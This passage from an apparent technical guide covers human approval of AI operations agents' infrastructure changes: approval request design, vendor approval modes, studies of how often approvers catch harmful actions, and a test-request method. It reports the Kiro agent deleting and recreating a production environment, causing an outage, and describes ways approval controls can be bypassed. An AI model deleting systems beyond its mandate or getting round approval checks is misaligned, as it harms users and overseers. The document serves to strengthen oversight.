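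Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, treats reversibility as one factor in judging an agent's risk. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people who receive too many approval requests may stop examining them, and advises organisations to check regularly that their human oversight still works.

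Both documents on agents allow some actions without individual approval but would keep it for actions such as deleting a production database. Neither sets a threshold for when approval is needed, so an operator still needs its own scores.

### One firewall rule at a hospital group and a bank

Suppose a hospital group and a bank, both in the EU, want their agents to add a firewall rule whenever staff install a new server. Without the rule, the central monitoring system can't reach the new server. The rule lets one monitoring server connect to one port on the new server, inside the same data centre. Each organisation wants to approve this class of change once instead of approving each rule.

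The AI Act is unlikely to stop either. Their internal networks are not on the list of critical digital infrastructure, and connecting a server to a monitoring system is not a safety function.

The hospital group comes under its country's NIS2 law, so it should look there first for any national requirement to approve changes. The implementing regulation does not cover hospitals as such, but if a separate company within the group runs IT for the hospitals, that company may count as a managed service provider and have to follow point 6.4. Even then, the company could assess and test the rule once as a class, then let the agent proceed and record every instance. The group should exclude servers connected to medical devices from the rule unless the manufacturers' terms allow the change. If the hospitals take card payments, the group should also exclude the payment systems or handle them under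 PCI DSS.

The bank must also have the class approved by someone outside the network team that runs the agent, and ensure that the agent cannot widen it, for instance by adding a second port. The approval should state the purpose of the rule, the systems it covers, the tests and the method of removal. The agent must then record and verify each new rule. The bank must review its firewall rules regularly, at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. The review must include the agent's rules, because a mistaken one may cause no visible fault for weeks.

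For servers that handle card data, the bank also needs its PCI DSS assessor to accept the class approval. Until then, the agent can prepare the rules for those servers and an engineer can approve each one.

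## Setting up the approval step

Even a careful engineer who must approve each firewall rule or routing change can't stop a bad one if the agent's request leaves out a fact she needs, or if the agent then runs something other than what she approved.

### From evidence to record

An approved change goes through seven steps.

1. The agent gathers evidence with commands that only read data, and keeps the raw readings so that the approver can check them.
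2. It drafts a plan, which covers the suspected fault, the repair, the signs of success and the way back.
3. It submits the exact commands and their target to an approval service, a separate program that stores requests and decisions.
4. It waits. It may keep reading data, but it changes nothing.
5. After approval, an executor runs the stored commands. The executor is the program that holds the login details for the device, so the agent never needs them.
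6. The agent verifies that users have their service back, which is a stricter test than whether the commands ran.
7. The approval service records the request, the approver, the time, the output of the commands and the result.

Microsoft describes much the same order for its Azure SRE Agent, an operations agent for systems in the Azure cloud. In Microsoft's example, an alarm reports high memory use on a production web service, and the agent proposes a restart because memory use has climbed for over two hours, nobody has deployed new software recently, and a restart fixed a similar fault before. The example includes no evidence against the diagnosis, no alternative repair and no expiry time. This may be enough information for a restart that takes a service down for a minute, but an engineer needs more before she changes how a whole company connects to the internet.

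### A complete request for a routing change

Suppose four offices and a customer website reach the internet through one data centre, which has connections to two providers, A and B. The routers choose between providers by a number, the local preference, and the higher number wins. Routes from A have 200 and routes from B have 100, so all outgoing traffic uses A. Early one afternoon, packets sent through A start to go missing. The agent proposes lowering A's number to 50 on the router edge-1, which would move outgoing traffic to B. These are the commands, for a Cisco router:

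```
configure terminal
route-map FROM-PROVIDER-A permit 10
set local-preference 50
end
clear ip bgp 192.0.2.1 soft in
```

The first four lines change the policy. The last line makes the router apply the changed policy to the routes it has already received from A, without dropping the connection. The rest of the request could look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 4127, from the operations agent, 14:21. Target: edge-1, configuration version 88 |
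| Diagnosis | Provider A is losing outgoing packets somewhere beyond edge-1 |
| Evidence for | Loss through A rose from under 0.1% to 6% at 14:02. Test packets sent out through B reach all 20 test destinations without loss, even though the replies return through A. The port on edge-1 shows no errors, and nobody has changed its configuration since Monday |
| Evidence against | Provider A's status page shows no fault, and A has not answered the ticket opened at 14:09. Five of the 20 destinations show no loss through A, so the fault may affect only some routes |
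| Expected effect | Outgoing traffic moves to B within two minutes, and loss falls below 0.5% within five. Incoming traffic still arrives through A |
| Blast radius | 1,800 people in four offices, and the website. If B silently drops the traffic, they all lose internet access until rollback. B can carry 10 gigabits per second; the load would be 3.1 now and about 6 at the busiest hour |
| Other work | None now on either router or provider. Provider B has maintenance planned at 22:00 tonight |
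| Rollback | Set the number back to 200 and repeat the last command, over the separate management connection that staff tested last week. This takes about two minutes. The agent does it without a new approval if loss through B exceeds 1%, or B's load exceeds 8 gigabits, in the first 30 minutes |
| Alternatives | Wait for provider A: adds no new risk, but the loss continues. Disconnect from A: moves incoming traffic too, but leaves no backup. Move only the affected destinations: smaller blast radius, but needs a filter that nobody has tested |
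| Expiry | 14:36, or at once if anyone changes edge-1's configuration or B starts losing packets |

An agent can easily put too little in the "evidence against" row. If it finds nothing, it should list what it checked, because "none" could also mean that it didn't look. In this request, the five healthy destinations might lead the engineer to prefer a narrower change. She might also notice the maintenance at 22:00. The offices would go offline then unless the traffic had moved back to A, so she might add a reminder to the ticket for 21:00.

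Her approval covers the rollback as well as the change. Otherwise the agent would have to wait for a second approval while its mistake kept 1,800 people offline. Similarly, the operations agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, writes mitigation plans that include steps to check that the change worked and to undo it.

### Tying the approval to what runs

The executor must run exactly the commands that the reviewer approved. When the agent submits a request, the approval service can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the commands or the target. The executor computes the fingerprint again just before it acts and refuses to run the commands if the two fingerprints differ. The approval screen should show the stored commands as well as the agent's description of them, because the description may be wrong.

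The same command can do different things at different times. A command that selects "all routers whose names begin with edge" might affect three devices today and four after someone installs another. The request should therefore list the matching devices instead of the pattern, and the executor should act only on that list.

In AWS's DevOps Agent, each decision resumes one particular paused tool call, according to *ApprovalAction*, a page in AWS's technical reference. An approval must specify the operation and the resource, such as adding a route to a certain routing table, and can also fix further details with what AWS calls argument pins. An approval that fixed only the operation and the table would also match a call that used the same table to send traffic to the wrong place, so approvals for routing changes also need to pin the destination and the next hop.

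Approvals should also expire. The evidence in request 4127 describes the network at 14:21, and by 16:00 provider A may have repaired the fault. AWS lets an approver approve a single call or let the agent reuse the approval for up to four hours. Reuse saves time when an engineer has to repair twenty identical servers, but it turns the approval into temporary permission for a class of actions, and the approver should judge it on that basis.

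Even within the fifteen minutes, the executor should recheck the conditions the approval relied on, as with the blast radius checks for the two switches. Traffic figures change every second, so the request has to list which differences matter. If edge-1 is now on configuration version 89, the request goes back to the engineer with the difference marked.

The agent must not be able to approve its own request. Its account should not have permission to record decisions, and the approval service should ignore the word "approved" in any ticket or chat message that the agent could have written. The agent also should not have access to the approver's login tokens, the approver's open browser sessions, or the settings that determine which actions need approval.

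### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

The approver needs the authority to accept the risk and enough knowledge to read the commands. For request 4127, the approver is the network engineer on call. A duty manager has the authority but may not know whether 50 is the right number.

In Azure SRE Agent, only users with the Administrator role can approve actions. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends this role for managers of reliability engineers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. First responders get the Standard User role, which lets them request an action but not approve it. This separates requesting from approving, but it also means that a first responder who has been working on a fault can't approve the repair. Administrators can make requests too, so the roles alone would not stop them from approving their own. Whoever creates the agent automatically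 becomes an Administrator, and a team should check whether that person should still have the role.

Two approvers make sense for an action that scores 3 for blast radius or reversibility, as the routing change does for blast radius. An engineer who tells the agent which change to make is the real requester, so someone else needs to approve it. At a bank, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires an independent approver whoever requested the change. An extra approver adds delay, and only a test can show how much that person raises the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers block.

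The team has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers. For request 4127, the service could call the engineer on call at 14:21, her backup at 14:26 and the duty manager at 14:31. At 14:36 the request expires. The agent then takes new readings and submits a new request, and the duty manager decides whether to use the emergency change process. The calls should go over a mobile network that doesn't depend on the equipment at fault.

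An unanswered request must not count as approval. If the agent goes ahead after fifteen minutes without an answer, it is working at the level "act unless vetoed in time", and nobody has cleared this routing change for that level. While it waits, the agent can still do work that needs no approval, such as sending its measurements to provider A.

### Approval and permission

An organisation needs an approval step to decide whether a particular action may go ahead, and permissions to restrict what the agent's account can reach. Each can limit the damage when the other fails, though neither protected the PocketOS database.

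An Azure SRE agent can only read by default, and its owner has to grant it permission to change anything. If it lacks a permission it needs, it can ask to borrow a user's, but only an Administrator can agree. According to Microsoft's guide to the two settings, this rule applies whether or not the agent is set to ask for approval. An agent with read-only access therefore has to involve a person in every change, even if somebody has switched off its approval step. However, the Administrator lends the agent her own permissions, which may go far beyond what the job requires.

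### Azure's Review and Autonomous modes

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, which corresponds to "act after approval", the agent proposes an action and an Administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, which corresponds to "act and report", the agent acts immediately and reports what it did.

A new agent starts in Review mode, but users set the mode separately for each incident response plan (instructions for handling one kind of incident) and each scheduled task, and both of these default to Autonomous. An engineer who sees "Review" on the agent's settings page and then creates a response plan without changing its mode has allowed the agent to act without approval in those incidents, within its permissions.

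Even in Review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as Azure or Kubernetes commands (Kubernetes runs applications across many servers). It can send emails, post to the chat service Teams and query outside data sources without approval. Any of these actions could pass on a password that the agent found in a log.

Tool policies fill part of this gap. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, an Administrator can set a rule to allow, ask about or deny any tool, and write rules for particular commands, such as those that delete something. A hook, which is a script or AI model that checks each call before it runs, takes priority over these rules. For a tool that Review mode does not cover, the results are as follows.

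| Control on the tool | In Review mode | In Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs | Runs |
| "Allow" rule | Runs | Runs |
| "Ask" rule | Waits for approval | Runs |
| "Deny" rule | Does not run | Does not run |
| Hook that returns "ask" | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |

The first row matters to network teams. If they connect the agent to another company's firewall or network controller, the agent could make changes through that connection without approval, even in Review mode, unless someone sets the connection or the tool to require it.

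The third row shows that an "ask" rule has no effect in Autonomous mode. It can also fail in Review mode, because an "allow" rule overrides it and Microsoft states that any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation. A Standard User could apparently add one to skip an approval she has no right to give. "Deny" rules are stronger. Only a hook can override them, only Administrators can create hooks, and the system logs each override. A team that wants a person to approve an action in every mode should use a hook that returns "ask", then test it with an ordinary user's account.

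### How AWS and HPE arrange it

In August 2026, AWS gave DevOps Agent the ability to make changes. AWS's *What's new* states that this ability is off by default and that the audit log records which operator gave each approval. By December, AWS's *Document history* called the product AWS Ops Agent and described repair plans that run one stage at a time and that an operator can stop or roll back.

AWS separates permission from approval more strictly than Microsoft does. Takayama (2026) quotes the AWS guide and tests the setup in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the upper limit on what it can do. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation and resource. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains. The agent will not delete resources, even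 if the role allows it and an operator approves.

Takayama tested the agent on two faults in a demonstration system. When a firewall rule was missing, the agent planned the repair but could not carry it out, because adding such a rule was not on AWS's list. When a route was missing, it asked for approval, added the route and restored the connection. The test also showed that AWS's ready-made role permits almost everything except managing accounts and identities, so a team should write a narrower one in case an operator approves something carelessly.

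HPE's network assistant, Marvis, has no approval step of this kind. HPE's *Self-Driving Marvis Actions* divides actions into "driver-assist" and "self-driving". For driver-assist actions, Marvis explains the problem and a person starts or makes the repair, while Marvis carries out self-driving actions alone. An administrator can switch each type of action to self-driving for the whole organisation or for one site, which works like adding an entry to the list of standard changes.

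HPE states that Marvis's self-driving permission is off by default, but lists three exceptions. Unless somebody turns these actions off, Marvis resets stuck switch ports and the ports of failing internet connections. Nobody can turn off the third action, which adjusts how Wi-Fi channels are chosen around radar signals. A hospital that assumes a person approves every change would need to know about these exceptions, because Marvis could reset a port connected to a medical device.

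| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent | HPE Marvis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for changes | Review for a new agent; Autonomous for new response plans and tasks | Off; approval required once enabled | A person starts the repair, with three exceptions |
| What one decision covers | The proposed action | One call, or matching calls for up to four hours | One type of action at one site or all sites |
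| Limits that remain after approval | Agent's permissions; no deletions | Role, AWS's list and temporary credentials; no deletions | Three attempts at a port reset; one firmware upgrade a day at each site |

### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption

In December 2025, Amazon had an incident that involved both approval and permission. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

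According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. The newspaper also described another incident involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

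Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder reports that Amazon described the other incident as not affecting a "customer facing AWS service".

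The accounts differ mainly over whether to blame the tool or the permissions. Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved, though it called this a coincidence, and told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its public reply, it did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, a statement that CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports too. Neither side explains what happened to that request in December. The engineer may have approved the deletion or set Kiro to act without asking. Users can turn the prompts off, and an AWS post describes running Kiro this way, with standing permission to write files and run commands, while a developer reviews the code before it goes live. That review protects the live system only if Kiro's account can't reach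 the system directly.

Whichever happened, the approval default was weak protection. If Kiro asked for approval, it asked the person who had given it the job, whose permissions already allowed it to delete the environment. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if she had clicked "approve" without reading. A colleague reviewing the request might also have stopped it, provided the request made clear that the repair began with a deletion.

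An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, as Amazon says, but she would have had to choose to delete the environment. According to the newspaper, Kiro made that choice. Permissions that are acceptable for an experienced engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent working on her behalf.

Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards. The Decoder argues that adding these only after the incident casts doubt on the claim of simple user error. That is weak evidence against Amazon, because peer review is also a sensible response to a mistake with permissions. The more practical uncertainty is whether the reviewer checks each change or only who gets access to production. Checking each change would give her a chance to catch a deletion like this one. If she checks only access, an engineer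 who has it could still let an agent delete an environment without anyone else seeing the plan.

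## Testing whether approvers catch harmful actions

Peer review stops a deletion like Kiro's only if the reviewer notices it. A team can estimate the catch rate of its human approvers, or of a program that reviews actions, by measuring the share of harmful actions they catch. In the largest test described here, people had a very low catch rate, though they worked in conditions quite unlike those of a network operations centre.

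### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this works. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

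The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that checks each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
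|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the ones it allowed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. The gain could be even smaller if people check less carefully when they know a program is checking too.

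The programmer Simon Willison points out on his blog that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose those points at random. If it didn't, some of the decline could come from hasty testers getting through more requests.

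With so many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. Whether the figure applies to other people and other work is much less certain. The testers included no network engineers, were not working on their own code, and would have faced no consequences for a mistake. An on-call engineer who approves a change to her own company's router knows the equipment and will have to deal with the outage if she is wrong. She would probably do better, but we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

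Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default for many customers. It gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who blocks everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a routing policy change is one of these.

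### Why a high approval rate proves little

In normal use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests to run a command. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, which may be true, but a low rejection rate doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. An engineer who blocks exactly those 10 has an approval rate of 99% and a catch rate of 100%. A colleague who rejects 30 requests at random looks stricter, with an approval rate of 97%, but will usually catch none of the harmful ones. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which requests were harmful.

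Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another design or forgot to mention a requirement. The difference is therefore weak evidence that they catch more harmful actions when reviewing plans.

The same problem affects the best-known statistic on change boards. *Implementing technology change*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Change boards at the 23 firms that supplied the main data approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. The FCA questioned whether boards work as a check, and suggested that many perform more of a "flight control" role.

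About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. If boards reviewed 1,000 such changes and approved 900, about 34 of the approved changes would have caused incidents. The boards would have caught 100 of 134 harmful changes, or 75%, if every rejected change would have caused an incident, and none if no rejected change would have. The FCA's figures fit either case. Boards may also prevent harm without rejecting anything, because engineers who expect questions may fix a weak proposal before they submit it.

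Changes sent to boards caused incidents 3.8% of the time, more than twice the 1.6% rate for all changes. This doesn't show that boards make changes riskier, because firms send them their most complex changes, and people at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity. Emergency changes, which go through a shortened process, caused incidents only 1.5% of the time. The FCA warns that this rate may be low because an incident was already open when staff made the change.

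### What DORA found about outside approval

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme, surveyed almost 1,000 people who build and run software about their organisations for *Accelerate* (2019). Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from a change board, senior manager or other outside body were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA looked for evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes and found none. Its data supported the idea that extra approvals slow teams down, which leads them to release larger batches of changes less often, and that these larger batches fail more.

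The 2.6 figure may partly reflect slow releases, because DORA's performance groups depend partly on speed. Low performers released software between once a month and once every six months. A board that delayed every change would push a team towards that group even if it caused no extra failures. The result on failed changes is more relevant because an approval step is meant to prevent failures.

That result is only a correlation from one survey, in which people described their own organisations. Teams with many failures may have set up boards because of those failures, which could hide any benefit the boards had. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. It recruited respondents by advertising online and asking people to pass the survey on, so they probably came mostly from organisations that already knew about DevOps, the practice of having development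 and operations staff work closely together.

The 2019 report also muddles the earlier evidence by stating that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that teams with more approval had fewer failures. This is probably a slip. A 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*).

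DORA still recommends review, but by a colleague on the same team and supported by automated tests. Its current guidance warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. The network engineer who approves request 4127, the routing change, is much more like that colleague than like a board. DORA's findings are therefore a reason not to send an agent's requests to a weekly committee, but they provide little evidence about whether the engineer on call should review them.

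The FCA's data offer mixed support for DORA's advice. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, but firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered its sample too small to draw a conclusion from the second result.

### Why people miss harmful requests

**Automation bias.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An engineer who approves a restart because the agent misdiagnosed the fault makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks tonight's maintenance on provider B because the request doesn't mention it.

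In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students an automated aid for a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it more often than students who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered aviation, medicine and military work. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review showed that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, as an engineer does during an outage.

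Experiments give some idea of how much wrong AI advice sways people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Experts didn't abandon correct judgements more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

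In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. A sample of the general public then switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases, and a sample from the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. An approver usually sees the agent's diagnosis before forming her own, so she may be easier to mislead than the people in either experiment.

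Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four of the latter had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no knowledge of the task or no stake in it. This is another reason to expect network engineers to do better than Anthropic's testers.

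People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The approver for a good operations agent faces the same difficulty, because the fewer harmful requests the agent makes, the less she expects one.

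**Fatigue.** The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were in a hurry. Of the 16 people studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. Too many requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval.

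**Lack of independent information.** An approver who sees only what the agent tells her can check whether its account makes sense, but not whether it is true. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

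### People supervising agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who programmed with an AI agent. Each completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, although participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team therefore can't rely on approvers' own confidence to judge how well they catch harmful actions.

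Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no such effect. This suggests that an approver of routing changes should be someone who knows routing, even if a colleague has used the agent for longer. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another group.

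Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Finding and repairing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers are better. Still, a three-second approval is a warning sign if the request contains five commands and a page of evidence.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display would help people catch an agent's mistakes. Twelve people judged answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. One display showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added a list of the task's requirements, marked as met or not, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the first display and 77% with the second, but the researchers did not consider this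 a meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

Participants who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6). The researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. An approval screen that turns the agent's account of its own checks into green ticks could mislead an engineer in the same way, so she needs to see the reading from the router or the monitoring system.

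None of these people ran networks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real workplaces are only beginning. Writing about networks relies more on argument, and some of it is about bias in the software rather than in the people supervising it. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), for example, describes an agent with automation bias that shuts down mobile cells after a faulty alarm it did not verify. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at Extreme Networks argues that approval can become "more of a click than a considered choice". He offers no measurements, and his company sells network automation.

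### Remedies with some evidence

**Fewer requests.** The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is the best reason to expect that approvers would catch more if they had fewer requests to read. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment didn't test the effect of cutting the number of requests. One way to cut requests is to give standing permission for a narrow class of action, as with standard changes. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that offers such permissions, for instance to send email only to addresses at one company. Participants granted them 3.5 times as often as they granted the unlimited permissions in an ordinary tool, and they then received fewer requests. The study didn't measure whether they read the remaining requests more carefully. Nobody reviews the actions that no longer need a request, so a team should remove approval only for those it has good reason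 to trust.

**Review of plans.** A plan can reveal a harmful sequence of steps that each look reasonable alone, but it can also hide an error in one of them. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. An engineer should therefore see the plan and the exact commands together, as in request 4127. She could then approve both at once, which would also reduce the number of requests.

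**Approvers can diagnose the problem before seeing the agent's diagnosis.** This gives them a view of their own to compare with the agent's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, as the experts who gave up correct estimates of tumour cells show. For the routing change, the approval screen could first show only the packet loss, the test results and recent changes. The engineer would write down what she thinks is wrong, then open the agent's diagnosis and plan. If the diagnoses differ, she would investigate before approving. This takes several minutes, so it makes more sense for routing changes than for access point restarts.

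Having the agent explain more is a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it by making the answer easy to check. A link to the raw measurement is therefore more useful to the approver than more text about why the agent is confident.

Rejecting an action should also take no more effort than approving it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If engineers can approve an action with one click but have to complete a form to reject it, they will catch fewer harmful actions.

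**Harmless test requests.** A test request looks like a real one but contains a deliberate error, and nothing runs if the approver accepts it. Airport security has used this method for years, with software that adds images of weapons to luggage X-rays. With tests, approvers more often see requests they should reject, and they can learn from their mistakes.

A study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that learning from feedback may help people catch defects, but that their alertness soon fades. Halfway through the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the rise. People also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the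 hidden defect. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that regular tests would work better than one exercise a year.

### Estimating a catch rate from 40 test requests

Suppose a network team wants to know its catch rate for routing policy changes. Two senior engineers write 40 test requests based on past incidents and near misses. One request copies request 4127 but sends the rollback over the connection that the change might break. In another, the description names edge-1 but the commands name edge-2. Both engineers must agree that each change would do harm and that a careful approver could tell from the information available to her.

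The approval service marks tests in a record that approvers can't see, and it never passes test commands to the executor. The team should first confirm with a harmless command that this works. Approvers know that tests will come, but not when. As soon as an approver decides, the service tells her that the request was a test and explains the error, so that she doesn't start work on a nonexistent fault. Managers should agree beforehand not to discipline anyone over the results, or approvers may start rejecting anything doubtful to protect themselves.

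The tests should be rare and spread across shifts and busy periods. If a team handles 50 real requests a week and adds two tests a week, it will finish 40 tests in 20 weeks, and tests will make up about 4% of all requests. Running all 40 in one week would make harmful requests common, and approvers would probably catch more of them than they normally do. Tests during a real outage could delay the repair, so the team should use a practice exercise to measure how approvers perform under that pressure.

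Suppose approvers block 28 of the 40, counting a rejection only if the approver identifies the error or asks a question that would expose it. The estimated catch rate is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%, but another 40 tests would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples, gives a range for the true rate. In the formula, p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

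```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
       = (0.70 + 0.048) / 1.096 = 0.6825

margin = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
       = 1.96 × 0.0765 / 1.096 = 0.1368

interval = 0.6825 ± 0.1368 = 0.55 to 0.82
```

The true catch rate for requests like these could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. Other results would give these ranges.

| Blocked out of 40 | Catch rate | 95% interval |
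|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 20 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| 40 | 100% | 91% to 100% |

Even a team that blocks all 40 test requests might miss nearly one harmful request in ten. The uncertainty is wider than the table shows, because the formula assumes the 40 decisions are independent. If five engineers each handle eight tests, one careless engineer can account for most of the misses. The result also depends on how hard the tests are. A team that tests only obvious errors, such as deleting a whole configuration, learns nothing about how often its approvers notice a missing backup link.

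The team should check for unnecessary rejections over the same 20 weeks. A senior engineer can take a random sample of the real requests that approvers rejected and judge whether each was sound. If the catch rate is 90% but approvers also reject a third of the good repairs, they may just be rejecting whatever looks unfamiliar.

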